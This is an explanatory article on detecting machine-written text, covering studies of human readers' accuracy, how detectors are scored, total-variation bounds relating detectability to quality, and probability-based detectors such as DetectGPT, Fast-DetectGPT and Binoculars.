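# Statistical detection of machine text that people cannot recognise, and what it says about quality

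## How well people recognise machine text, and how detection is measured

Machine-text detection means working out, from a text alone, whether a person or a computer program wrote it. A detector is any procedure, carried out by software or a human reader, that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written. Interest in detection grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when teachers, editors and officials began to doubt who had written the texts they were reading. Detection also matters for supervising AI systems, because people often supervise a model by reading what it writes. If software finds regular differences that readers miss, it is worth knowing whether those differences are related to errors, falsehoods or poor reasoning.

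Readers and software can perform very differently on the same texts. Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, took 100 public comments from a Japanese government website, on subjects such as post offices and marine resources. In December 2024 they had seven AI systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini, write 50 comments each from a title and a role such as "business person". They then counted features of style, a method called stylometry. The features were function words (the particles, conjunctions and punctuation that carry grammar more than content), neighbouring pairs of parts of speech, and the patterns in which function words attach to other words inside a phrase. A random forest, which is a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, was trained on 449 of the texts and tested on the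 one left out, and this was repeated for every text. It classified 99.8% of them correctly, and its only mistake was a human comment that it labelled as machine-written.

In January 2025 the same researchers showed eight of these texts, one from each source, to an online panel, and kept the answers of 403 people who had followed the instructions and taken at least three minutes. Of these readers, 45.2% judged the human comment to be human and 47.9% judged it to be a machine's. They correctly identified the machine comments about 44% of the time, slightly less often than they mistook the human comment for a machine's. The comment they most often judged to be human came from OpenAI's o1, at 59.3%.

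The comparison favoured the random forest, which had hundreds of labelled examples of exactly this kind of text, while the readers had none. The survey also used only one text from each source, so the 45.2% may reflect the oddities of a single comment. The classifier's accuracy depends on how the machine text was produced. In earlier work, Zaitsu and some of the same colleagues found that accuracy fell to roughly 90% when ChatGPT had a sample comment to imitate. Still, the texts contained a strong signal of their origin that most readers missed.

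### What a language model does

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word; "unhelpful" might split into "un" and "helpful". The token "Paris" gets most of the probability after "The capital of France is", while hundreds of tokens share it after "My neighbour is". To write, the program picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. It picks each token using a sampling rule, and many sampling rules depart from the model's probabilities, for instance by excluding unlikely tokens.

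The model learns its probabilities from a huge quantity of text, most of it written by people. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on instructions, on people's preferences between answers, and on rewards for things like correct solutions. Every chatbot in the Japanese study had gone through post-training. The early experiments on human readers used base models, which is one reason to be careful about applying their results to chatbots.

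### Scoring a detector

Most software detectors produce a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector wrongly labels machine-written, and the false negative rate is the share of machine texts that it wrongly labels human-written. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate.

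Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, combines the false positive and false negative rates in proportions that depend on how common machine text is. Suppose a school receives 10,000 essays, 100 of them written by a model. One detector labels every essay human. Another has a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 5%.

| | Labels everything human | Misses 10%, wrongly flags 5% |
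|---|---|---|
| Machine essays caught, of 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Human essays flagged, of 9,900 | 0 | 495 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 95% |
| Share of flagged essays that a model wrote | none flagged | 15% |

The useless detector has the higher accuracy, even though the other one finds nearly all the machine essays. A pupil whose essay the other detector flags is still probably innocent. With the same error rates, but on a test set with equal numbers of human and machine essays, that detector's accuracy would be 92.5%, and 95% of the essays it flagged would be machine-written.

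A common way to avoid this problem is to report AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how rare machine text is, which makes it useful for comparing detectors. But it can hide what a user most needs to know, which is how much machine text a detector catches at a tolerable false positive rate. Suppose two detectors both have an AUC of 0.8. The first scores 80% of machine texts above every human text and the other 20% below every human text, so it can catch 80% of them with no false positives. The second detector's scores for human and machine texts form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, so it catches only about 13% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

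The relevance of these figures depends on how the detector is used. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) points out that missing a machine text usually does little harm, while a false accusation does serious harm to the person accused and is hard to rebut. So for accusations, performance at a low false positive rate matters more than average accuracy. A supervisor who uses a detector only to decide which outputs to read twice can tolerate many more false alarms.

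### Readers near chance

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known evidence that people fail to recognise machine text. The study recruited 780 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each five short texts (stories, local news or recipes). Half of the texts came from people and half from one of two OpenAI base models, GPT-2 or the much larger GPT-3. Readers given GPT-2's text identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time. Readers given GPT-3's text were correct 49.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

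The readers' explanations help explain this. Nearly half of the reasons that Clark and colleagues sampled concerned form, such as spelling and tone, and a quarter concerned content. Readers drew opposite conclusions from the same feature, such as taking a spelling mistake as proof of a person or of a machine. Many also underrated the technology, and readers guessed "human" two thirds of the time on the GPT-3 set.

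Clark and colleagues then tried to train a new group of 1,170 people. Written advice on what to look for brought accuracy to 52%. Three practice texts with the answers explained brought it to 55%, and three practice pairs, each with one human and one machine text on the same prompt, brought it to 53%. Only the 55% was a statistically significant gain over no training, and it was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. The training took a few minutes at most, so the experiment doesn't show how much people can learn. Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) found in *Real or Fake Text?* that students who tried to spot where GPT-2 took over from a human writer improved over time when course credit depended on their score.

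Most studies of chatbots have found similar average accuracy. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices. Only two of the 24 accuracy estimates for text had a confidence interval entirely above 50%.

In one of the larger recent experiments, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of news fragments written by people or by one of six models from four developers. Participants rated each fragment on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The average for each model fell between 0.44 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, and human fragments scored about the same as machine ones (p = .38). Loth and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell the two apart.

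That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. A p-value of .38 means that if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance 38% of the time. This does not show that there is no difference, because a study with too little data can give the same result. About 98% of the fragments in the pool were machine-written. If participants saw human fragments in that proportion, only about 46 judgements concerned human text, and a study of that size would miss a true difference of a quarter of a standard deviation more than half the time. (The paper does not report the count, and its t-value and effect size are consistent with several hundred, which would make the result firmer.) To show that two sets of scores are equivalent, researchers have to name in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then show that the data rule out anything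 larger. Loth and colleagues ran no such test. They also found that participants who reported more familiarity with fake news judged the source more accurately (r = .35), which is hard to reconcile with a flat statement that humans cannot identify the source.

In a starker case from the review by Ramos, two people who assess applicants for a physical therapy degree identified machine-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Ramos computed the confidence intervals from the number of raters, so with two raters an interval around 98% runs from about 33% to 100%. The pair therefore does not count as better than chance.

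A statistically significant effect can also be too small to be useful. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot's help and warned half of them that a detector would scan the result. Across 1,999 paired comparisons, judges picked the warned writer's piece as the human one 54.13% of the time. The p-value is about 0.0002, but the test treats the comparisons as independent even though they reused the same few texts. Even if the effect is real, anyone relying on it would be wrong nearly half the time.

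### Readers who do far better

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors...*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) got a very different result by choosing readers with this experience. They took 150 English non-fiction articles from American publications such as the *New York Times* and had a model write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. Five readers judged all 300 articles without any feedback. Their majority vote missed one machine article, written by OpenAI's reasoning model o1-pro, and never mistook a human article for a machine's. Some of the machine articles had been paraphrased, and 30 came from o1-pro with detailed instructions to avoid the habits these readers had said they looked for.

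Four other readers, who either did not use chatbots or did not use them for writing, judged the first 60 articles. They labelled 56.7% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones as machine-written, which is close to chance. They were nearly as confident as the experts.

Frequent use is only part of what set the five apart. Two of them used chatbots daily and three weekly, but one of the four poor readers was also a daily user, though not for writing. More importantly, Russell and colleagues selected the five on performance. One had stood out in a pilot. The researchers then recruited ten more people with similar experience, gave them five hard articles, and kept those who passed that screen and then reached 90% on the first batch of 60. The scores on that batch therefore overstate the experts' accuracy. But the vote made only one error on the other 240 articles, which were new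 to the experts, so luck in the selection cannot explain the result. The study shows that some people can recognise machine text very well, but not how common they are, even among heavy users.

Pooling the five readers' votes also contributed much of their accuracy. One of the five caught only 16.7% of the plain o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones, because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. The five looked for different clues, so one reader's mistakes rarely decided the vote.

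### A group, a kind of text and a task

The finding that people fail to recognise machine text therefore applies to particular readers, texts and tasks, and changing any of these can change the result considerably. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) had 19 native speakers with experience of language models judge texts in nine languages. Their accuracy averaged 87.6%, ranging from about 50% on Arabic dialect tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles to 100% on some sets of news, although many of these figures came from a single person. The researchers suggest that tweets are hard because they are short, and that models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data contains so much of it.

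Picking the human text out of a pair was generally easier for these readers than judging one text alone. Expecting machine text also helps. In a small study of online conversation that Ramos includes, accuracy was 85% among people who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot and 52% among those who did not. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that two raters were good at spotting survey answers from chatbots, and attributes this mainly to respondents making no effort to disguise them.

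None of these experiments directly measures how well readers would recognise text from the models of late 2026. The newest model that Russell and colleagues used came out in December 2024, and the newest in the news study, GPT-4o, came out in May 2024.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of machine text often slide between three statements:

1. People cannot tell machine text from human text. This is human indistinguishability, and it always refers to a given group of people in a given test.
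2. No detector can tell them apart. This covers every possible procedure, including ones that nobody has built yet.
3. The machine text is as good as the human text. This is quality parity, and it needs a stated measure, such as the number of factual errors or the ratings of informed readers.

Software can detect machine text that people cannot tell from human writing. With the Japanese public comments, the panel did poorly on texts that a fairly simple classifier sorted almost perfectly. If one detector fails, that does not prove that no detector could work, because a better one may still succeed.

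Machine text that people cannot recognise is not necessarily as good as human text. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 readers with a background in machine learning to assess research paper abstracts. Some were human-written, some were written entirely by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and some were human-written and then edited by the model. Readers could not reliably tell which was which, yet they rated the fully machine-written abstracts lowest and the edited ones highest. Some readers had been told where each abstract came from, which may account for part of the gap. The ratings measured how clear and trustworthy an abstract seemed, and an abstract can seem both while misreporting the paper.

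## What detectability implies about quality in principle

If even the best possible detector cannot separate two kinds of text, they must be nearly equal in quality on average, but a detector's success implies nothing about quality. The limit on how far the two can differ in average quality depends on total variation distance (TV), a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

### The best possible detector

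Imagine that people and a model answer the same question, and that only four answers are possible.

| Answer | Probability among people | Probability from the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 10% |
| D | 10% | 0% |

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any set of answers. Here the model gives answer A 60% of the time and people give it 40% of the time, and no set of answers has a larger gap, so TV is 0.2. Halving the sum of the differences in all four rows gives the same number. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no text could come from both.

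A detector that gives a yes-or-no verdict is in effect a set S of texts that it flags. Write M(S) for the probability that a machine text falls in the set and H(S) for the probability that a human text does. The detector's balanced accuracy, meaning the average of its accuracy on machine texts and its accuracy on human texts, is

½ [M(S) + 1 − H(S)] = ½ + ½ [M(S) − H(S)].

The best detector maximises M(S) − H(S), whose maximum is TV by definition. The best balanced accuracy is therefore 1/2 + TV/2. In the example that is 60%, which a detector reaches by flagging only answer A.

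In general, the best detector flags a text whenever the model is more likely than people to write it. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives this rule, the likelihood ratio test, as the optimum that practical detectors approximate. Nobody can apply it exactly to real writing, because nobody knows how likely people are to write a given page. Even a detector with the exact probabilities would make mistakes. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that the overlap between the two distributions sets the error rate, and a better classifier cannot remove that overlap. Answer B is equally likely from both sources, so it contains no evidence about who wrote it.

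TV also depends on which people and which model are compared. Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human writing, since a child in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft write very differently. Garland (2026) shows in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that a detector's false positive rate for a particular writer is at least its detection rate minus the TV between that writer and the model. If one student's essays have a TV of only 0.05 from the model's, a detector that catches 80% of machine essays must wrongly flag at least 75% of that student's essays, even if it does well on the class as a whole.

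### The dispute over whether detection must fail

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned TV into a limit on AUC. At any threshold, the share of machine texts that a detector catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV, and it cannot exceed 100%. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the share caught against the false positive rate. The area under the highest curve that these two limits allow is

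AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

A TV of 0.1 therefore limits AUC to 0.595, and a TV of 0.5 limits it to 0.875. The best detector often falls short of this limit. For the four answers above, the limit is 0.68 and the best detector's AUC is 0.635. A detector reliable enough to support accusations needs a much higher TV, at least 0.89 if it is to catch 90% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that detection will get harder, because better models will imitate people more closely and so reduce TV. Their evidence for this is thin. They could not measure the TV between real texts, because there are too many possible texts, so they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of group labels. By this measure, larger versions of GPT-2 were closer to the web text they were trained on. But merging tokens into groups can only hide differences, so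 the measured distance is a lower limit on the true one and could shrink while the true distance stayed the same. GPT-2 is also a base model, so the result may not hold for models that have had post-training, which pursues goals other than imitation.

In the main reply, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a detector often has more than one text, such as all the posts from one social media account. If the posts are independent, the TV between collections of posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, unless the two distributions are identical. The number of posts needed is roughly proportional to 1/TV². For example, if a detector's scores form two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.9 takes about 52 posts when the TV for a single post is 0.1, and about 5,200 when it is 0.01.

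Their experiments are consistent with this. The AUC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as passages got longer. When a simple classifier saw two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. The second increase seems too large, because under the bell-curve model doubling the evidence would only raise the AUC from 0.73 to about 0.81. Something else in the set-up may have helped, perhaps passages that appeared in both training and test pairs.

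*Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) extends the theory to show that detecting partly human-like machine text requires longer samples. If half of a model's sentences follow the human distribution exactly, the total variation distance (TV) per sentence halves, so detection requires about four times as many sentences under the 1/TV² rule.

Sadasivan and colleagues object that the reply assumes independent samples. Sentences in one document are related to each other, and a teacher can hardly ask a pupil for fifty essays. Chakraborty and colleagues have a version for dependent text, but it still assumes that the text divides into independent groups, and an author's habits affect everything they write. Schnell notes that the two results don't contradict each other. One describes what happens as the distributions move closer together, and the other how much more evidence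 helps when a difference remains. More text never makes the best detector worse, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the error to zero.

### Why a reader notices nothing

A difference too small to notice in any one sentence can become obvious when software adds it up over a long text. Suppose a detector adds up the natural logarithms, measured in nats, of the probabilities that a language model gives to each token in a text. A token that scores 0.1 nats higher than another is about 10% more probable. Suppose also that tokens in machine text average 0.1 nats higher than tokens in human text, and that in both kinds of text the standard deviation across tokens is 2 nats, a factor of about seven in probability.

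If the tokens are independent, the gap between the average totals grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the spread of the totals grows only with its square root. Treating the totals as bell curves gives these results:

| Length | Gap between average totals (nats) | Standard deviation of totals (nats) | AUC | Machine texts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.1 | 2 | 0.51 | 1% |
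| 20 tokens, about a sentence | 2 | 9 | 0.56 | 2% |
| 300 tokens, about a page | 30 | 35 | 0.73 | 7% |
| 3,000 tokens | 300 | 110 | 0.97 | 66% |

The machine's average shift at any one word is a twentieth of the ordinary variation between words, so no word looks wrong. To detect the shift, a reader would have to estimate the probability of every word to within a few per cent, without consistently erring in one direction, and keep a running total for ten pages. People read for meaning and remember what stands out, and nothing in this example stands out.

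The table overstates how well detection works because it assumes independence. Some subjects and writers are more predictable than others, and this variation does not average out over a longer text. Suppose the overall average also varies between texts of the same kind, with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats per token. The AUC at 3,000 tokens then drops from 0.97 to 0.75, and it never rises above 0.76 however long the texts are. To do better, a detector needs to allow for subject and writer, or to use other features as well.

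The same arithmetic explains why a model can predict human text very well and still be detectable. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* gives the standard bound that TV is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is how many more nats the model loses than a perfect predictor on an average human text. For the bound to guarantee a TV of 0.1 or less on a 300-token text, this excess loss must be below 0.00007 nats per token.

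### From detection to quality

Let q(x) be any quality score between 0 and 1 for a text x, such as the share of its factual statements that are true. Write m(x) and h(x) for the probabilities that the model and people write x. The model's average score minus the human average is the sum, over all possible texts, of

q(x) [m(x) − h(x)].

This sum is largest, and equals TV, when q is 1 for every text that the model is more likely to write and 0 for every other text. The same argument works with the signs reversed. So for any quality score between 0 and 1, the gap in average quality is at most TV. Garland uses this inequality for the scores that detectors produce, but it holds whatever the score is meant to measure.

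If the best possible detector has a balanced accuracy of 52%, then TV is 0.04, and average quality can differ by at most 4 points on a scale of 100. This holds for accuracy, clarity, usefulness and even qualities nobody has thought of measuring. But the bound only limits how much the model's texts differ from the human texts in the comparison. If 30% of those human texts contain a serious error, between 26% and 34% of the model's texts may too.

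A large TV permits a large gap in quality but does not imply one. Suppose a developer takes a model that writes exactly as people do and adds the same rare, invisible character to the end of every answer. A simple program can detect the model's texts almost perfectly, and TV is close to 1, but the answers are as good as before. TV also does not indicate whether the human or machine answers are better. Machine answers could be easy to detect because they contain fewer mistakes.

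A model can also have a serious fault even when TV is tiny. Suppose its answers follow the human distribution except that one in 1,000 recommends a fatal dose of a medicine, which the people in the comparison never do. TV is 0.001, and the best possible detector is right 50.05% of the time on a single answer. The inequality still holds, since the share of safe answers differs by exactly 0.001, but a small average difference doesn't rule out rare disasters. If one answer can do up to $10 million of harm, a TV of 0.001 allows an average extra harm of $10,000 per answer.

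More answers help a great deal in this case. The chance that 1,000 independent answers include at least one fatal recommendation is 63%, and for 3,000 answers it is 95%. The 1/TV² rule gives about a million. That number describes the hardest cases, in which every text contains a little weak evidence, although Chakraborty and colleagues present it as a requirement. A detector that recognises a rare and unmistakable flaw when it appears needs only a few times 1/TV answers. Choosing the questions can help even more. Schnell points out that, in general, an examiner who asks questions can look for those on which two sources differ, while a detector with a finished text cannot. If the fatal advice always appears in answers about one medicine, a single question about that medicine exposes it.

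### What the failure of one judge shows

Near parity is guaranteed only if the best possible detector fails, and no experiment tests that detector. A balanced accuracy of 70% from a real detector proves that the total variation distance is at least 0.4, but an accuracy of 50% proves nothing about the distance, as Garland notes.

A judge who perceives only some features of a text can show, at most, that machine and human text are equal in the qualities that depend on those features. A reader with no reference books can perceive tone and fluency but not whether a cited court case exists, so machine text that such readers cannot tell from human text may still be full of invented cases. Even for tone and fluency, readers' failure to tell the texts apart shows equality only if they make the best possible use of what they perceive. The readers in the GPT-3 experiment by Clark and colleagues did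 not, since they disagreed about what the same clue meant.

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) made a similar argument in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*. They wanted to measure a model by twice the error rate of the best possible detector, which equals 1 − TV. Since that detector cannot be obtained in practice, they asked how well a detector could do with a limited set of features. Adding features can only reduce the error of the best detector that uses them. So a low error on some set of features can show that a model's text is far from human writing, but a high error "cannot certify that it is good".

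Human judges can miss a lack of variety. Suppose people would use any of 1,000 good sentences and a model always uses the same one. A judge who sees that sentence once has no reason to suspect it. Hashimoto and colleagues tested this by asking crowdworkers to rate how typical news headlines were, including headlines from a summarisation model whose sampling rule favoured likely words. A classifier that used only those ratings to tell the model's headlines from human ones was wrong 46% of the time, close to guessing. When it could also use the probability that the model gave to each headline, its error fell to 13%.

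### Prompt and answer together

Comparing answers without their questions can miss the most important failure, an answer that does not fit its question. Suppose a "model" responds to each question in a large set with a good human answer to a different question in the set, using each answer once. The total variation distance between its answers and the human answers is 0, but nearly every response is useless.

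The inequality still holds, but only for qualities of the answer alone, such as grammar. Correctness also depends on the question, so TV has to compare pairs of prompts and answers to bound the gap in correctness. Hashimoto and colleagues define their ideal detector this way. In many studies of human readers, including the one by Clark and colleagues, the judges saw only the finished text, so even perfect judges could not have detected failures that depend on the prompt.

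Producing convincing text can also be much easier than answering a prompt. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of sentences that state the prime factors of a large number. A program that chooses the number itself can write such sentences easily by picking two primes and multiplying them. A program that receives the number in its prompt has to factor it, which computer scientists believe is infeasible for large enough numbers. A detector can check the answer with one multiplication, but only if it sees the number and the factors together.

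### Detectors with limited computing power

TV can be misleading because it allows for every detector that could exist in principle, including ones that would take longer than the age of the universe to run. Programs that generate text usually make their random choices with a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short random number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. A 256-bit seed allows at most about 10⁷⁷ different answers to a prompt. These are such a tiny fraction of all possible 300-token texts that a person would almost never write one of them, so the TV between the program's texts and human texts is close to 1. But a detector that used this difference directly would have to try every seed.

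Sadasivan and colleagues deal with the problem by defining a "computational total variation distance", the largest difference in probability that any efficient yes-or-no test can detect. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the text. Their bound on AUC holds for efficient detectors when the computational distance replaces TV. With a good pseudorandom generator, this distance is almost the same as it would be if the choices were truly random.

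If no efficient algorithm can tell two kinds of text apart, they must score nearly the same on every quality that an efficient algorithm can measure, because otherwise that measurement could be used to tell them apart. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, uses this argument to show that if no efficient algorithm can detect a watermark without the secret key, the watermark does not reduce any quality that an efficient algorithm can measure.

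Even if no feasible test can distinguish machine text from human text, the two may differ in qualities that are infeasible to check. Suppose someone multiplies either two or three large secret primes, publishes only the product, and asks how many primes were used. The person who chose the primes always answers correctly, while a model that guesses is right half the time. The total variation distance (TV) between their question-and-answer pairs and the gap in correctness are both 0.5. But for large enough numbers, no publicly known method can tell which answers are right in a feasible time, so in practice the guesses can't be distinguished from the correct answers.

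This matters for language models because their basic training pushes them towards passing efficient tests. Cao and Vempala proved a result of this kind for recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running memory. Their tests are networks below a chosen size that take as input the text so far and the next k tokens. If such a test could separate the model's continuations from real ones, lowering the probability of the continuations it flags would reduce the model's average error in predicting the next token. So a model whose prediction error would barely fall with a slightly larger network must already pass every test of that size. Some of these tests check correctness, such as whether each step of a calculation follows from the one before.

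The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest possible prediction error for a network of the given size, which real training does not guarantee. The model also has to be considerably larger than the tests, so a larger detector may still succeed. The computing time allowed to the model grows exponentially with k, so the theorem does not imply that a language model can factor large numbers quickly. Finally, the tests compare the model's output with its training text, so a model that passes every test can reproduce the mistakes in that text as often as they occur there.

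## Detectors that use token probabilities

Nobody can run the likelihood ratio test on an ordinary essay, because the probability that a human would write that text is unknown and the user rarely knows which model might have written it. The detectors in this section instead use one or two freely available language models, called reference models, to give every token in the text a probability. Most of these detectors are called zero-shot because they turn the probabilities into a score without training on labelled examples.

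### Perplexity

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. The surprisal of a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the four surprisals are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08 nats. Their average is 1.21, and the perplexity of the text is e^1.21, or about 3.36. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | cₜ) ],

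where xₜ is the token at position t and cₜ is the text before it. A perplexity of 3.36 means that the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a series of choices among 3.36 equally likely tokens.

The oldest detector of this kind is a likelihood threshold, which flags every text with a perplexity below a chosen value. It can work well. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared human answers to questions with ChatGPT's answers of similar length. Under the largest version of GPT-2, the median perplexity was 26.4 for the human answers and 6.4 for ChatGPT's. Across five reference models and a second set of answers from Mistral-7B, a small open model, AUC ranged from 0.89 to 0.93. The perplexities depend heavily on the reference model. Under the smallest GPT-2, the same human answers had a median of 44.3.

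Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Fast-DetectGPT* that machine text is more predictable because a model learns the habits of people in general, while each person chooses words for what they mean. That can't be the whole explanation, because training fits a base model's probabilities to human text. If the fit is good, human text is on average about as surprising as those probabilities imply, and text sampled from the unaltered probabilities should be too. A large gap therefore points to something that pushes the generator towards likelier tokens, such as a sampling rule that excludes unlikely ones, or post-training that concentrates probability on fewer continuations.

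### Counting ranks

A word with a probability of 5% adds the same amount to perplexity whether it was the most likely of hundreds of suitable words or an odd choice where another word had a probability of 90%.

Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, separated human from machine text by token rank. At each position, their program ranks all possible tokens by probability and records the rank of the actual token. It then counts the tokens ranked in the top 10, from 11 to 100, from 101 to 1,000, and lower. A simple classifier using these four counts reached an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for one using the average probability. Words outside the top 100 were about 2.4 times as frequent in the human texts as in the machine texts. The test was small, with 50 articles from each of six sources, and the human sources included children's books and scientific abstracts, so differences in genre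 may have made the texts easier to separate.

GLTR also coloured each word by its rank so that readers could see the pattern. In a group of 35 students, accuracy at judging texts rose from 54% without the colours to 72% with them.

### Comparing a text with altered copies

Ranks don't remove the effect of the subject. A routine match report is more predictable than a poem, whoever writes it. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, dealt with this by comparing each text with slightly altered copies of itself, which share its subject and most of its wording. The method has four steps:

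1. Hide random two-word stretches until about 15% of the words are missing.
2. Fill the gaps with a second language model, and repeat until there are about 100 altered copies.
3. Calculate the log probability of the original and of every copy under the model suspected of writing the text, and take the difference d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃), where x̃ stands for a copy.
4. Divide d(x) by the standard deviation of the copies' log probabilities, and flag the text if the result is above a threshold.

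DetectGPT is based on the idea that machine text lies near a local peak of the model's probability, so almost any small change makes it less likely. Changes to human text may make it more or less likely. DetectGPT had an average AUC of 0.97 on news articles that five open models had continued from their first 30 tokens, compared with 0.83 for detection by average log probability.

DetectGPT was slow because the model had to score about 100 altered copies of every text. It also worked best with the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, which OpenAI did not provide for ChatGPT. With a substitute model, its AUC on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4 was only 0.72 in tests by Bao and colleagues.

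Their own method, Fast-DetectGPT, removes the need for copies. When a reference model reads a text, it already gives a probability to every token that could have stood at each position. The detector can therefore compare each actual token with its alternatives, leaving the text before it unchanged. The score is

[ log p(x) − μ ] / σ,

where μ is the average total log probability that would result from redrawing every token from the model's probabilities, and σ is the standard deviation of that total. Both can be calculated exactly from a single reading of the text.

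Suppose that four tokens are possible at every position, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The expected surprisal is then 1.21 nats per token. The four-token text above has the same average, so it scores 0. A four-token text with the most likely token at every position scores 1.8, and a 100-token text of the same kind scores 9.

Fast-DetectGPT cut the computing time for one set of experiments from about 22 hours to 4 minutes and raised the AUC on ChatGPT and GPT-4 text to 0.93. In the original experiments, machine texts scored around 3 and human texts around 0. Text sampled from a model's unaltered probabilities would also average 0 when scored by the same model, so the higher machine scores again suggest that something had pushed the generators towards likely tokens.

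### The unseen prompt

A chatbot writes in response to a prompt, which the detector almost never has. If someone asks for a story about a capybara who studies astrophysics, the prompt makes the words "capybara" and "telescope" highly predictable for the chatbot. A reference model given only the story assigns those words low probabilities, so the story has a high perplexity and looks human. Gehrmann and colleagues noted in 2019 that a hidden opening text would change the probabilities. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2026) calls this by its usual name, the "Capybara Problem", and describes Binoculars, a 2024 detector designed to solve it.

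Binoculars uses two closely related models, q and r. It divides the surprisal of the actual text under q by the surprisal that q would assign, on average, to tokens drawn from r:

B(x) = Σₜ [ −log q(xₜ | cₜ) ] ÷ Σₜ Σᵥ r(v | cₜ) [ −log q(v | cₜ) ].

The inner sum runs over every possible token v. The numerator is the logarithm of the perplexity and the denominator is the logarithm of the cross-perplexity, each multiplied by the number of tokens. A low ratio indicates machine text. *CrisisFake* (2026) tested the method with five families of models, using a base model as r and the same model after post-training as q.

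Suppose, using invented numbers, that the capybara story averages 3.2 nats per token and a human news report averages 2.8. By perplexity alone, the story looks more human. But the story's strange subject also makes the next word harder to predict, so its expected surprisal might be 3.8, compared with 2.7 for the report. The ratios are then 0.84 for the story and 1.04 for the report, so the story correctly looks more machine-written. The correction is only partial, because neither model gives "capybara" much probability when it first appears, and the denominator doesn't make up for that.

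Fast-DetectGPT can also use two models, where r supplies the alternatives and q supplies the scores. In this setup, it subtracts the same expected surprisal that Binoculars divides by, which helps explain why the two detectors often succeed and fail together.

A more direct approach is to give the reference model a substitute for the missing prompt. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Response, Always a Response*, put the same general introduction before every text, telling the model that what follows is its own answer to a user's request. Their detector, EchoPrompt, then averages

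log p_chat(xₜ | introduction, cₜ) − log p_base(xₜ | cₜ)

over the text, where p_chat comes from a model that has had post-training and p_base from its base model. Across three benchmarks of mostly older machine text, its average AUC was 0.96, against 0.90 for both Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT and 0.80 for plain likelihood.

Plain likelihood sometimes outperforms the more elaborate methods. *SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) compared them on two benchmarks with a different reference model. On RAID, likelihood had an AUC of 0.78 and Binoculars 0.72, but at a false positive rate of 5%, likelihood caught only 8% of the machine texts and Binoculars 37%. On EvoBench, likelihood was ahead on both measures. The ranking of these detectors therefore depends on the reference model, the texts and the false positive rate a user can accept.

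### How surprise varies along a text

Perplexity is an average, so very different texts can have the same perplexity. The four-token text has surprisals of 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, where each extra bit halves a token's probability. A text with a surprisal of 1.75 bits at every token would have the same perplexity but no variation. Early commercial detectors such as GPTZero included a measure of this variation called burstiness. *To Burst or Not to Burst* (2024) criticised that measure as too coarse and proposed calculating the variation token by token.

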